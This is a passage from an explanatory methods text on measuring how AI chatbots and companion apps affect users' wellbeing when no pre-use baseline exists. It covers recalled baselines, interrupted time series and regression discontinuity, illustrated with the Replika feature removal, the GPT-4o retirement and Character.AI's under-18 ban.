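The researchers estimated that adopting ChatGPT increased leisure browsing to roughly four and a half times its previous level (a rise of about 150 log points). Time on productive tasks such as education and job searches didn't change. They concluded that ChatGPT made those tasks quicker and left people more time for leisure.

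The estimate is fragile, however, because the instrument has only a small influence on adoption. Households one SD more exposed were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The implied difference in leisure browsing between more and less exposed households is about 0.025 × 150 = 3.75 log points, or 4%. If more exposed households had increased their leisure browsing by 4% for some other reason, that would explain the entire effect. For example, a household with a student in 2021 may have spent a lot of time on educational sites, then less after the student graduated. Blank and colleagues adjusted for age, income, region and broad browsing habits, which should reduce this problem but might not remove it.

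More leisure browsing also doesn't necessarily mean greater wellbeing. Someone who spends an extra hour watching videos may be enjoying free time or may have stopped going out. The data left out phone use and everything people did offline. Phone histories could help, for instance by showing whether someone called friends less often after they started using a chatbot. But fewer calls don't always mean less contact, since friends who move in together may also stop calling each other.

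### Asking people to remember

When there are no records, researchers can ask people how they felt before they started using a chatbot. In *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, Prati and Senik tested how accurate such memories are. They used four long-running surveys from the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Germany, in which more than 60,000 adults had answered questions about their current and past life satisfaction. On average, people remembered being less happy than they had been and so overstated how much their lives had improved.

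People who currently felt happy exaggerated their improvement, while those who felt unhappy exaggerated their decline. *Was I Happy Then?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, calls this "a certain confusion between feeling happy and feeling better".

A comparison group doesn't cancel out these errors if users and non-users differ in how happy they are. Suppose that life satisfaction has always averaged 6.0 out of 10 among users and 7.0 among non-users. The less happy users remember having been at 6.3, and the happier non-users remember 6.8. Difference-in-differences then gives

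(6.0 − 6.3) − (7.0 − 6.8) = −0.5

The chatbot appears to have lowered satisfaction by half a point, although nobody's satisfaction has changed.

It would be hard to correct for this because memory can also err in the other direction. *Technology and Reflection* describes *mood-congruent memory*, in which a low mood brings unhappy memories to mind more easily. That could make an unhappy person's past seem worse than it was, whereas Prati and Senik found that unhappy people overstated how much their happiness had declined. Both findings can be right, since remembering particular events is different from judging how one's life has changed. But a researcher wouldn't know whether to adjust a remembered baseline up or down.

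People also often reconstruct past feelings from their present view of the events that caused them, according to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*. Someone who now thinks a chatbot rescued them may therefore remember the months before it as worse than they were. People's beliefs about themselves also influence their memories, and *Misremembering Solitude* examines whether these beliefs distort how people remember feeling when alone, which is close to what a loneliness study would ask.

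Even if people remembered the past perfectly, they might judge it by different standards now. After a year with a companion that always answers at once, someone might describe a quiet evening as lonely when they would once have considered it normal. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* calls this change in internal standards *recalibration*. It seems to be common among people who are ill. Ten of the 14 studies reviewed in *Response shifting*, all based on patients' own accounts, reported signs of it. Recalibration is a problem for real baselines too, because a rating of 5 today may not mean what it did two years ago.

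Health researchers sometimes try to deal with this by using a *thentest*, in which people rate their past again by today's standards. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* describes how this worked with brain tumour patients six months after surgery. A nurse asked them not to recall their original answers but to judge their earlier health afresh. The researchers then calculated

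recalibration = thentest score − original score

adjusted change = current score − thentest score

Suppose Ana scored 4 for loneliness two years ago and scores 5 today. If she now rates that earlier time as a 5, her standards have apparently shifted by one point and her loneliness hasn't changed. But this holds only if she remembers the earlier time correctly. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery patients, notes that there is no valid way to separate shifted standards from faulty memory.

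Most chatbot users don't have an original score, so researchers would have only the two 5s and couldn't calculate how far Ana's standards had apparently shifted. Asking her for facts is probably safer, such as whether she was living alone or had just lost a job when she started using the chatbot. Her answers wouldn't show how lonely she was then, but they could help researchers match her with someone who was going through the same thing.

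## What can a trend before and after a change show?

When a developer replaces a model or removes a feature on a known date, researchers can study the effect without a pre-exposure baseline, because users may already have been answering surveys or posting online for months. In an *interrupted time series*, researchers use that earlier data to project how wellbeing would have changed anyway, then compare the projection with wellbeing after the change.

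### Two lines and a jump

The usual model is *segmented regression*, which fits one straight line before the change and another after it:

Y = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × after + b3 × (time since change) × after + error

Y is the average score in a given week, and "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on.

- **b0** is the level at the start of the series.
- **b1** is the weekly trend before the change.
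- **b2** is the immediate jump or drop when the change happens.
- **b3** is how much steeper or flatter the trend becomes afterwards.

The projected score without the change is b0 + b1 × time, so the estimated effect in any later week is b2 + b3 × (time since change).

Suppose a developer asks its users every week to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average starts at 6.00 and rises by 0.02 a week as winter turns to spring. In week 10 the developer releases a new model. This lowers the average by 0.15 at first, but the drop shrinks by 0.01 a week as people get used to the model.

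| Week | Projected without the release | Observed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 6.00 | |
| 9 | | 6.18 | |
| 10 (release) | 6.20 | 6.05 | −0.15 |
| 15 | 6.30 | 6.20 | −0.10 |
| 19 | 6.38 | 6.32 | −0.06 |

The scores average 6.09 over the ten weeks before the release and about 6.19 over the ten weeks from then on. Without the release, the second average would have been 6.29, so the release lowered life satisfaction by about 0.1 points. A developer who compared only the two observed averages would instead report a gain of 0.1 points. *RITS*, a paper on software for these analyses, makes the same objection to simple comparisons of averages.

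The projection is a guess, and it becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. If satisfaction would have levelled off at 6.18 after week 9, the drop in week 10 is still 0.13, but the average effect over the ten weeks is roughly zero. Researchers can usually trust the estimate of the immediate effect more than estimates of later effects.

In *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016) demonstrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Using 59 months of hospital records, they estimated that the ban reduced admissions for acute heart problems by 11%. They left out b3 because they expected an immediate drop and no change in trend. They advise choosing the shape of the effect before looking at the results, because researchers who try several shapes may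 fit one to chance fluctuations.

Readers also need to check how the researchers counted time, because it affects what b2 means. Lopez Bernal and colleagues' general equation multiplies "after" by the time since the start of the study, not since the change. The two lines are the same, but in the worked example b2 would be −0.25 instead of −0.15, because it would measure the gap between the lines at week 0. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a paper on learning losses when schools closed, recommends centring time on the change, which makes b2 the jump on that date.

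### The effect of the change on people already using the chatbot

Segmented regression estimates how a release affected people who were already using the chatbot, but it can't show how using the chatbot at all has affected them. If the chatbot had lowered everyone's satisfaction by half a point years earlier, both lines in the example would be half a point lower, but b1, b2 and b3 would be the same.

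Researchers could check whether the trend in national wellbeing surveys changed when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. But people took up ChatGPT over several years, so no large share of the population started using it in any single week. Lopez Bernal and colleagues say this method works best for outcomes that respond quickly or after a known delay, so it would probably miss a gradual effect such as a slow loss of friends.

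### What else could move the scores

**Other events** may happen in the same week as the release, such as an election or a heatwave. Researchers can check for this with a comparison series from people the release didn't affect. If satisfaction falls by 0.15 among users and by 0.09 among similar people who use a different chatbot, the release can account for only the remaining 0.06. Researchers can also track an outcome that the release shouldn't affect, such as satisfaction with one's commute. If that falls too, something else is probably lowering people's answers. Neither check helps much if the developer raises its prices on the day of the release, since the price rise affects the same users and could easily leave their satisfaction with their commute unchanged.

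**Seasons and school terms** can produce a break in the trend at the same time every year. For example, a model release in early September coincides with many young users starting school or university. Researchers with several years of data can estimate the usual September change and subtract it. If they have only a few months of data, they need a comparison group with a similar share of students.

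Researchers can also rerun the analysis on *placebo dates*, when no release took place. If 6 of 40 placebo weeks show a drop of at least 0.15, the drop after the real release isn't very unusual.

**Correlated errors** make results look more certain than they are. A week of unusually low mood often follows another, but ordinary regression treats each week as separate evidence. If errors in neighbouring weeks correlate at 0.5, and the correlation fades steadily as weeks get further apart, an average over 30 weeks is about as precise as one over 10 independent weeks. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend plotting the errors to look for such patterns and, where they remain, using a model that allows for them.

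**A gradual rollout** makes a sudden change look gradual. If a tenth of users receive the new model each week, an immediate drop of 0.15 in each user's score appears in the overall average as a decline of 0.015 a week for ten weeks. Researchers can replace the "after" variable with the share of users who have the new model, or use the developer's logs to find the date each person received it. Individual dates are less useful if people choose when to update, because someone who is struggling may put it off.

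**Anticipation** means people react before the change. If users hear in week 7 that they are about to lose a model they like, their scores may fall in weeks 7 to 9. That early drop lowers the projection and hides part of the harm. Researchers can leave out the weeks between the announcement and the release, or estimate a separate break at each date.

**A changing mix of respondents** can lower the survey average even if nobody feels worse, just as new users can shift the averages in chat logs. After an unpopular release, for example, people who were already unhappy may start answering the survey to complain. The best safeguard is a fixed panel, in which researchers question the same people throughout, including those who stop using the chatbot. Researchers still have to check whether the unhappiest people are dropping out of the panel.

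### When Replika removed erotic roleplay

In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed the app's erotic roleplay feature without warning. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the removal followed action by Italy's data protection authority over risks to minors, but it also affected adult subscribers in other countries. Some of them experienced it as rejection by a romantic partner. The timing is useful to researchers because the company was responding to a regulator, not to a change in its users' moods.

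Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after this update and a later ChatGPT update. They labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative, identified its main emotion, and recorded whether it expressed loss or mentioned mental health. In the Replika community, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. Posts expressing sadness or anger over a loss also became more common. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed the loss of an attachment also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". In the ChatGPT communities, the share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33%.

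These are before-and-after comparisons, so they need the checks described above. In an earlier analysis of Replika posts alone, the team compared the results with the previous year. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023 but fell by 1 point after the same date in 2022, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. The share also fell after a different Replika update, in June 2023, so users don't seem to complain about every update. But the 11-point rise is less than half the 25-point rise in the published study, so the size of the increase is much less certain than its direction.

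The earlier analysis also counted posts containing phrases linked to poor mental health. Their share rose fivefold, from 0.13% of posts before the update (4 of 3,072) to 0.65% after it (63 of 9,721). The size of this increase is uncertain because the first figure is based on only four posts.

### Is a distressed forum evidence of distressed users?

After the update, posts in the Replika communities rose from about 93 a day to 374, and negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141. These totals are what we would see if the original 93 daily posts had stayed the same and 42% of the extra 281 had been negative. The whole increase in negative posts could therefore have come from people who visited the forum to complain, without any change in the mood of those who normally posted there. The update may have upset those people, but the figures can't show how they felt before it, or how the many users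 who never post felt.

The labels have limits as well. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that a classifier had labelled sad, they found explicit sadness in 65. In 60 the writer linked it to changes in Replika, and in 40 to having completely lost their companion. So most posts labelled sad do seem to be about the update, but a substantial minority aren't explicitly sad. Posts labelled joyful increased too, mostly because people were making ironic jokes, sharing fond memories or swapping ways around the filter.

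Changes in what people talk about can also make a forum look more distressed. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) applied segmented regression to a forum for people with AI partners, using the release of GPT-5 as the break. It tracked the mood of posts and the daily share of posts on each topic. If posts about the release are gloomy and other posts are as cheerful as before, the forum's average mood will fall. That fall wouldn't show that its members feel worse in general.

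De Freitas told Boles that he expects these forum users to react more strongly than the average person, partly because they may have fewer friends offline. But he doesn't think such differences fully explain the reaction. Researchers could test this directly with a fixed panel of ordinary users.

His team also ran experiments, which avoid the problem of who chooses to post. In one, 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Those who read that their companion would turn cold and reject them rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 among those who read that nothing would change. The rating fell from 51 to 39 when users could go back to the old version. In another experiment, 302 users imagined improvements. They expected to mourn more (40 compared with 14) if their companion became able to love hundreds of other users at once, although they agreed that this version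 was technically more capable.

The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so differences between the descriptions caused the differences in the answers. This supports the idea that users mind losing the relationship, not just a feature they paid for. But people were predicting their grief over an imaginary update and could be wrong about how strong or lasting it would be.

### Nineteen changes instead of one

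Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company shut down, restricted or altered a chatbot that people used for companionship. Nineteen of these had a clear date and enough Reddit activity for an interrupted time series. The researchers analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after.

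Their model extends the basic equation by estimating all 19 changes together, which makes the results for smaller communities more stable. It also includes daily scores from comparison communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, so that a news story that upset people across Reddit is less likely to look like an effect of the change.

Immediately after a change, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10% on average, compared with about 11% for suicidal expression and 6% for stress. These increases are modest. If 1 post in 100 had shown suicidal expression before a change, about 1.1 in 100 would do so afterwards, and the 95% interval for that estimate includes a slight fall. The rise in stress faded at a rate that would erase it in about two weeks, although that rate is also uncertain.

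Compared with other changes, those that took away something people needed to continue the relationship raised the odds of suicidal expression by a further 46% and of lonely language by a further 35%. The odds of lonely language also rose by about 49% more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations. These differences are rough because they come from only 19 changes, and companies that offer no help may also handle changes badly in other ways.

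The way Do and colleagues chose the changes is a bigger problem. They included a change only if users had completely lost access or there was already evidence that users had reacted badly to it. Their finding of distress is therefore much less surprising, and their averages don't apply to routine updates. They also used one date for each change, although some companies gave notice. The app Soulmate, for instance, announced its shutdown about a week beforehand, so some of its users' distress would have counted in the "before" period. Do and colleagues acknowledge both issues, and describe their results as changes in what communities express, not in individuals' mental health.

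### Reviews of Character.AI, version by version

App reviews offer many more possible break points, since developers release new versions all the time. In *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), Munira and Manikonda matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI, posted between May 2023 and September 2025, to the version of the app available at the time. For each version they calculated

change in rating = average rating of this version − average rating of the one before

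and called it a "shock" if the average moved by more than 0.3 stars in either direction.

Ratings went up and down repeatedly, and the falls were often larger than the rises. But the average size of the change from one version to the next was about 0.3 stars, so a "shock" is not rare. Some shocks may be due to chance. If individual ratings have an SD of 1.6 stars and two versions have 100 reviews each, their averages will differ by more than 0.3 stars nearly one time in five, even if people like both versions equally. The shock calculation also has no trend or comparison series, so it is a simpler and weaker design than segmented regression.

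Munira and Manikonda then compared the language of one- and two-star reviews after shocks with that of other negative reviews. Anger and sadness were only slightly more common after shocks. Most complaints were about content filters, login problems, advertisements, app faults and worse conversations. A few people wrote about loneliness or addiction, sometimes warning others to stop using the app. A low rating is therefore a poor measure of low wellbeing, because someone may give one star when they can't log in, and someone who feels addicted may have given five stars for months.

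The researchers aimed to compare public opinion of different versions, not to measure how each person reacted. They didn't follow individuals from one version to the next, and they collected no information that would identify reviewers. Reviews are poorly suited to following individuals anyway, because many reviewers post only once, often when something has just annoyed them. A fall in the average rating may mean that the same kinds of people like the app less, or that a different group is writing reviews.

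### Losing a companion and having one

Even conclusive evidence that people suffer when they lose an AI companion would not show that having one was bad for them. In this invented example, all three users become one point lonelier on the 3-to-9 scale when they lose their companion.

| | Had they never had one | With the companion | Just after losing it | Effect of having it | Effect of losing it |
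|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companion was helping | 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 | +1 |
| It made no difference, but the loss hurts | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 | +1 |
| It was doing harm, and the loss adds more | 4 | 5 | 6 | +1 | +1 |

An interrupted time series can estimate only the last column. De Freitas's team asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses. Replika scored 64 out of 100, below a pet at 75 but above every other product they asked about. Grief over losing a chatbot doesn't show that using it made people unhappy, just as grief over a pet doesn't show that the pet did.

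The loss does show that relying on a companion had made users vulnerable to a company's decisions. This vulnerability harms them only if the company changes or withdraws the companion. A developer deciding whether to retire a model needs to know about it, whichever row of the table the model's users are in.

The effect of a loss may also change with time. The third user might be back to 4 a year later, better off than with the companion, but Do and colleagues stopped counting after 14 days. There is little other research to draw on. In *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. They found only 14 that met their criteria, and half of those were qualitative. They searched only for open-access papers, so they may have missed some.

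Evidence about having a companion has to come from other designs. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily eased loneliness, about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief came back with each day's use over a week but didn't build up. This could fit the first two rows of the table, since brief relief after each chat doesn't show whether someone is less lonely overall than they would have been without the companion.

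Not everyone who stops using a chatbot suffers. Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks, and those users became less lonely. But they had volunteered, knew they could go back to it, and had mostly used it to get work done, so few of them were losing a companion.

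## When does a cutoff give a fair comparison?

When a rule limits a feature to people on one side of a cutoff, researchers can survey people on both sides on the same day. If people just either side of the cutoff are otherwise alike, comparing them is fair even without a pre-exposure baseline. Statisticians call this method *regression discontinuity*. When everyone gets a new model at about the same time, researchers have no comparison group and must rely on a projection.

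### A jump at the line

Suppose a developer gives each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on their recent messages, and moves everyone who scores 50 or more to a more cautious model. A month later it asks them all about loneliness on the 3-to-9 scale. The score is the *running variable* and 50 is the *cutoff*. Loneliness rises by 0.02 points with each point of risk, and the cautious model lowers it by 0.3. If scores are evenly spread, the developer will find:

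| Who is compared | Average below 50 | Average at 50 or above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.50 | 5.20 | +0.70 |
| Scores within 20 points of the cutoff | 4.80 | 4.90 | +0.10 |
| Scores within 5 points | 4.95 | 4.75 | −0.20 |
| Lines extended to the cutoff itself | 5.00 | 4.70 | −0.30 |

The cautious model looks harmful in the full comparison because the developer gave it to riskier, lonelier people. Narrowing the range removes most of this selection bias, and fitting a line on each side removes the rest. The equation is the one for segmented regression, with the score in place of time:

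Y = a + bD + c(X − 50) + dD(X − 50) + e

X is the score, and D is 1 for people who score 50 or more and 0 for everyone else. The jump at the cutoff, b, is the estimated effect.

The comparison is fair if average loneliness under either model alone would change smoothly with the score, with no jump at 50. Cattaneo, Titiunik and Vazquez-Bare (2019), in *The Regression Discontinuity Design*, stress that the result is local, meaning that it is the effect on people who score about 50. The cautious model might affect people who score 90 quite differently.

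Researchers have to decide how far from the cutoff to look, a distance known as the *bandwidth*. With straight lines fitted on each side, the expected squared error of the estimate is roughly

h⁴B² + V / (nh)

where h is the bandwidth, n is the number of people, B reflects how curved the true relationship is and V reflects how much individual scores vary. A wide bandwidth increases the first term, because a straight line fits a long curve badly. A narrow one increases the second, because fewer people remain. The best compromise shrinks slowly as the sample grows, so a study with 32 times as many people should use half the bandwidth. Cattaneo and colleagues advise choosing it by formula instead of by feel, and correcting the confidence interval for the curvature that remains.

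### When the cutoff only changes the odds

Some users may switch models themselves. Suppose 20% of people just below 50 use the cautious model anyway, and 80% of those just above it do. Crossing the cutoff then raises use of the model by 60 percentage points, and loneliness falls by only 0.18. In this *fuzzy* design, researchers divide one jump by the other, as they do with an instrumental variable:

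effect of exposure = jump in outcome / jump in share exposed = −0.18 / 0.60 = −0.3

The −0.18 is the intention-to-treat effect. The −0.3 applies to *compliers*, people who would use the cautious model if they scored just above 50 but not if they scored just below. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) lists two further assumptions. Crossing the cutoff must not push anyone away from the exposure, and it must affect the outcome only through the exposure. If the developer also sends everyone above 50 a worrying message about their mental health, the estimated effect of the model will wrongly include the effect of the message.

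Dividing also magnifies uncertainty. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) describes a study of 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lungs. Doctors were much more likely to order a scan using an injected dye if the result was above a cutoff. Patients above the cutoff were on average about ten years older than those below it, but the ages were much closer near the cutoff. The estimated effect of crossing the cutoff on a measure of long-term kidney function was −0.1 (95% CI −1.2 to 1.1). For patients who had the scan because of the cutoff, the estimated effect of the scan was −0.4 (−4.9 to 4.0). The second interval is almost four times as wide, despite the large sample.

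### Did people choose their side?

If users learn that a score of 50 gets them a model they dislike, some will tone down their messages to stay at 49, so a pile-up just below the cutoff would be a warning sign. If 1,000 people scored close to the cutoff and nobody adjusted their score, more than about 530 would seldom land on one side by chance. A split of 600 to 400 would therefore be strong evidence that people were adjusting their scores. McCrary's *density test* checks for this kind of jump in the number of people at the cutoff.

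But *Regression discontinuity design in perinatal epidemiology and birth cohort research* (2022) notes that the test is informative only when people shift across the cutoff in one direction. If 100 anxious users exaggerate their distress to get the cautious model and 100 others hide theirs to avoid it, the number of users on each side stays the same, but the groups become different.

Researchers therefore repeat the analysis with background traits in place of the outcome. Age, sex and length of use shouldn't jump at 50, since the cautious model can't have changed them. A wellbeing score from before the developer applied the cutoff is especially useful.

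Researchers can also test for an effect at a fake cutoff, such as 40, using only people below 50, who were all subject to the same rule. They can check whether the result holds with a different bandwidth or without the people closest to the real cutoff. A design can pass all these tests and still be wrong. *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications* (Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik, 2023) includes a study of chemotherapy guidelines as a cautionary tale because the data did not support the study's key assumptions.

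### When everyone crosses on the same day

Researchers sometimes use time as the running variable and the date of a model change as the cutoff. This is close to an interrupted time series with a narrow window. All users are on the same side of the cutoff at any moment, so the comparison is between days. The economists Catherine Hausman and David Rapson set out several objections to this design in *Regression Discontinuity in Time* (2018).

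When the cutoff is a date, researchers can't easily get more data near it. With a risk score, a larger survey finds more people near the cutoff, such as those who score 49 or 50. With dates, a larger survey only adds people who answered on the same few days and shared the same news and weather. Suppose 10,000 users rate their lives each day, with an SD of 2 between people, and shared influences move the daily average by an SD of 0.05. Comparing the ten days before a release with the ten days after gives a standard error of 0.024. Surveying a million users a day would reduce it only to 0.022. Adding months of earlier data would bring back the problem of guessing the trend, because those months are far from the cutoff.

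The density test doesn't help either, because every date occurs exactly once whether or not people reacted early. Moods on neighbouring days are also related, so the jump on the first day may differ from the eventual effect. And if the effect grows or fades, fitting a line to the following weeks can give a wrong estimate of the jump. Hausman and Rapson recommend trying different curves and placebo dates, and leaving out the days immediately around the change. Researchers can also estimate seasonal patterns from a long series first, then estimate the jump in a short window. These steps help, but a calendar date still gives weaker evidence than a cutoff that divides people on the same day.

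The cutoffs at ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika described below could be used to measure wellbeing, but no published study appears to have done so. Several of these designs depend on data that only the companies hold.

### The three ends of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT and retired several older models, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) describes how unhappy many of them were. Five days after the release, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying users. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

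| Step | Possible comparison | What it might show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, 7 August 2025 | Users before and after | Immediate effect of everything that changed at launch | Effect of the new model alone, or of having used GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o returns for paying users, 12 August | Change among paying users minus change among free users | Short-term effect of getting the option back | Effect on free users of getting it back |
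| OpenAI announces the retirement, 29 January 2026 | GPT-4o's remaining users before and after | Effect of the news | Effect of being without the model |
| GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, 13 February | The same users before and after | Further effect of the loss itself | Any distress that began with the announcement |

The August replacement changed several things at once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the day after launch, in a post quoted by Willison, that the system for choosing between models had broken for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He also promised to double usage limits for Plus subscribers. A fall in wellbeing that week could be due to the faults, the new model's manner or the loss of choice.

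9to5Mac's *OpenAI keeps GPT-4o active and doubles GPT-5 usage for some users* (2025) reported that GPT-5 was still reaching accounts more than 24 hours after launch, so for a day or so some people had the new model while others still had the old one. Comparing the two groups on the same day would be useful if OpenAI had chosen the order at random, but it had released earlier models to its highest-paying customers first. OpenAI could check its records to see how it chose the order this time. Even if the order was random, the comparison would measure only the effect of the first day or two.

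When GPT-4o returned on 12 August, only paying users got access. Payment isn't a running variable, because people either have a subscription or don't, so researchers can't compare those just above a cutoff with those just below it. They would need difference-in-differences, which assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if GPT-4o hadn't returned. Free users could also subscribe to get it back, and those who missed it most had the strongest reason to do so.

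OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by the time of its final retirement. These users paid at least $20 a month and had to select the model for every new chat, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. They were therefore among GPT-4o's most committed users, but too few to noticeably shift an average across all ChatGPT users, so researchers would have to survey them separately.

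The timing also complicates the comparison. To Vima describes one man who began crying when he learned that OpenAI planned to remove the model, so some of the harm came before the cutoff. OpenAI then removed it the day before Valentine's Day, when single people might have felt lonelier anyway.

Some users kept access to GPT-4o after the cutoff. Business and education customers could use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, found people trying to recreate it through OpenAI's service for programmers. This makes the cutoff fuzzy, and a fuzzy estimate would leave out the people who managed to keep GPT-4o, who may be the ones who would have suffered most without it.

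### What the protests can tell us

Research on the August change has mostly examined what people posted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, dated 6 to 14 August. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example by describing it as a friend, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. These figures include the 6% that did both.

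Lai argues that users' loss of choice turned individual complaints into a collective protest about their rights. The statistical evidence is an association between two kinds of wording in the same posts, which Lai warns against reading as causal. The posts came from just 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate for an audience. Lai did not measure wellbeing. The hashtag also arose in response to the change, so there are no earlier posts under it for comparison.

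Other studies suggest that the reaction varied widely between groups. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) covers the first 48 hours and found attachment language in 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English ones. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that at least 406 of 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 on the Reddit forum (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. In another analysis, emotional engagement accounted for only 1.8% of ChatGPT use. People who use ChatGPT this way seem to have been heavily overrepresented among those who complained, which could help a developer decide whom to survey.

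### Character.AI and the eighteenth birthday

An advantage of Character.AI's age rule is that researchers can compare people on both sides of it on the same day. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day at first, and less later. By the end of November, these chats should still have been available to someone a month past 18 but not to someone a month short of it.

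Some teenagers kept their open-ended chats anyway. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, describes weak enforcement and says it is easy to sign up with a false age. If researchers used the ages people gave the platform, they would be comparing honest 17-year-olds with a mix of adults and 17-year-olds who had lied. They should use true dates of birth, which people can't change, and treat the design as fuzzy. Suppose that among people who used Character.AI before the announcement, 40% of those just under 18 still have open-ended chats, compared with 90% of those just over. If loneliness is 0.1 points lower just over 18, the estimated effect of access is −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2 points.

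The survey has to include teenagers who left the platform after the ban. It also has to record ages in months or days. If it records only whole years, the closest groups to compare are 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds, some of whom are almost two years apart in age.

Users who lost open-ended chats also regain access when they turn 18. By May 2026, someone who had turned 18 the day before had spent almost as long without the chats as someone who would turn 18 the next day. Time without them falls gradually with age beyond 18, so a harm or benefit that takes months to develop wouldn't produce a jump in wellbeing at that age. To estimate the effect of losing the chats for a month, researchers would need a survey from late December 2025. They would use people's age on 25 November as the running variable, leave out anyone who had turned 18 since, and extend the line fitted to under-18s across the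 resulting one-month gap in ages.

Then there is everything else that changes at 18. In many countries people can vote, buy alcohol and open accounts on adult websites. (Leaving school is less of a problem, because it usually depends on the school year and not on the exact birthday.) *Correcting invalid regression discontinuity designs with multiple time period data* (2024) develops a way to use other periods to remove such influences. In its simplest form,

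effect of access = jump at 18 after the ban − jump at 18 before the ban

If people just over 18 were 0.10 points less lonely than those just under 18 before the ban, and 0.16 points less lonely after it, the estimated effect of access is −0.06 points. Researchers don't need to survey the same people twice, so an old survey of other teenagers could provide the earlier difference. But the estimate is only valid if the other effects of turning 18 stayed the same. Character.AI also gave users aged 16 to 18 a more restricted version before the ban, so the earlier difference may include some effect of the chatbot.

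Another possible running variable is Character.AI's estimate of a user's age. Briefly's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* says the company's new system infers users' ages partly from the characters they talk to. If that system produces a score with a fixed threshold, the company could compare users just above and just below it, whose scores are nearly equal. The threshold would determine access more directly than true age does. However, users who discover how the system works might choose different characters to get past it, and the estimated effect would apply only to people whose age was hard to infer. OpenAI has also introduced age prediction, so it may be able to make a similar comparison.

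### Replika's sign-up date

Replika's company removed erotic roleplay from the app in February 2023. On 24 March it partly reversed the decision by letting users who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version of their companion. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) recounts these events, but it compares posts from before and after the removal rather than users who signed up before and after 1 February.

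Only people who had joined before 1 February could get the feature back. The cutoff was hard to manipulate because nobody joining around that date could have known that the company would choose it seven weeks later. *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026) makes the general point that manipulation is unlikely when the relevant events happened before the cutoff. By late March, only someone with an older account could have moved to the eligible side.

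The two groups may still differ even if the cutoff is hard to game. A promotion that started on 1 February could have attracted a different sort of user, so researchers should check the number and background of people who joined each day. A more serious problem is that Italy's data protection authority issued its order on 3 February, and people who signed up after that might have heard about the controversy or found the feature already gone. That leaves perhaps two days of sign-ups on the later side of the cutoff that are comparable with those from late January.

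All these people had also known their Replika companions for a few days at most when the order came. Someone who had spent two years with a companion was two years from the cutoff, and there is little reason to think that losing or regaining the feature would affect that person in the same way as a new user. People on both sides of the cutoff could still talk to Replika, so the comparison is between two versions of a companion and cannot show how having one compares with having none.

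The estimate would also be imprecise. Erotic roleplay was a paid feature, and going back to the old version was optional. Suppose that 10% of people who joined just before the cutoff went back, and that researchers could survey 1,000 people on each side, which is probably more people than two days of sign-ups would provide. Using the SD of 1.34 from Hughes and colleagues' loneliness scale, the difference between the two sides would have a standard error of 0.06 points. Dividing by 0.10 to get the effect on people who went back raises the standard error to 0.6. The 95% interval would then extend about 1.2 points in either direction, on a scale that runs only from 3 to 9.

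## Can other places or groups stand in for the missing comparison?

When a government blocks a chatbot, or a company launches one in a single country, everyone there loses or gains access at the same time, so researchers have to look elsewhere for a comparison. They may not find another country that resembles the exposed one closely enough. *Synthetic control* addresses this by combining several unexposed places into a comparison whose past matches that of the exposed country.

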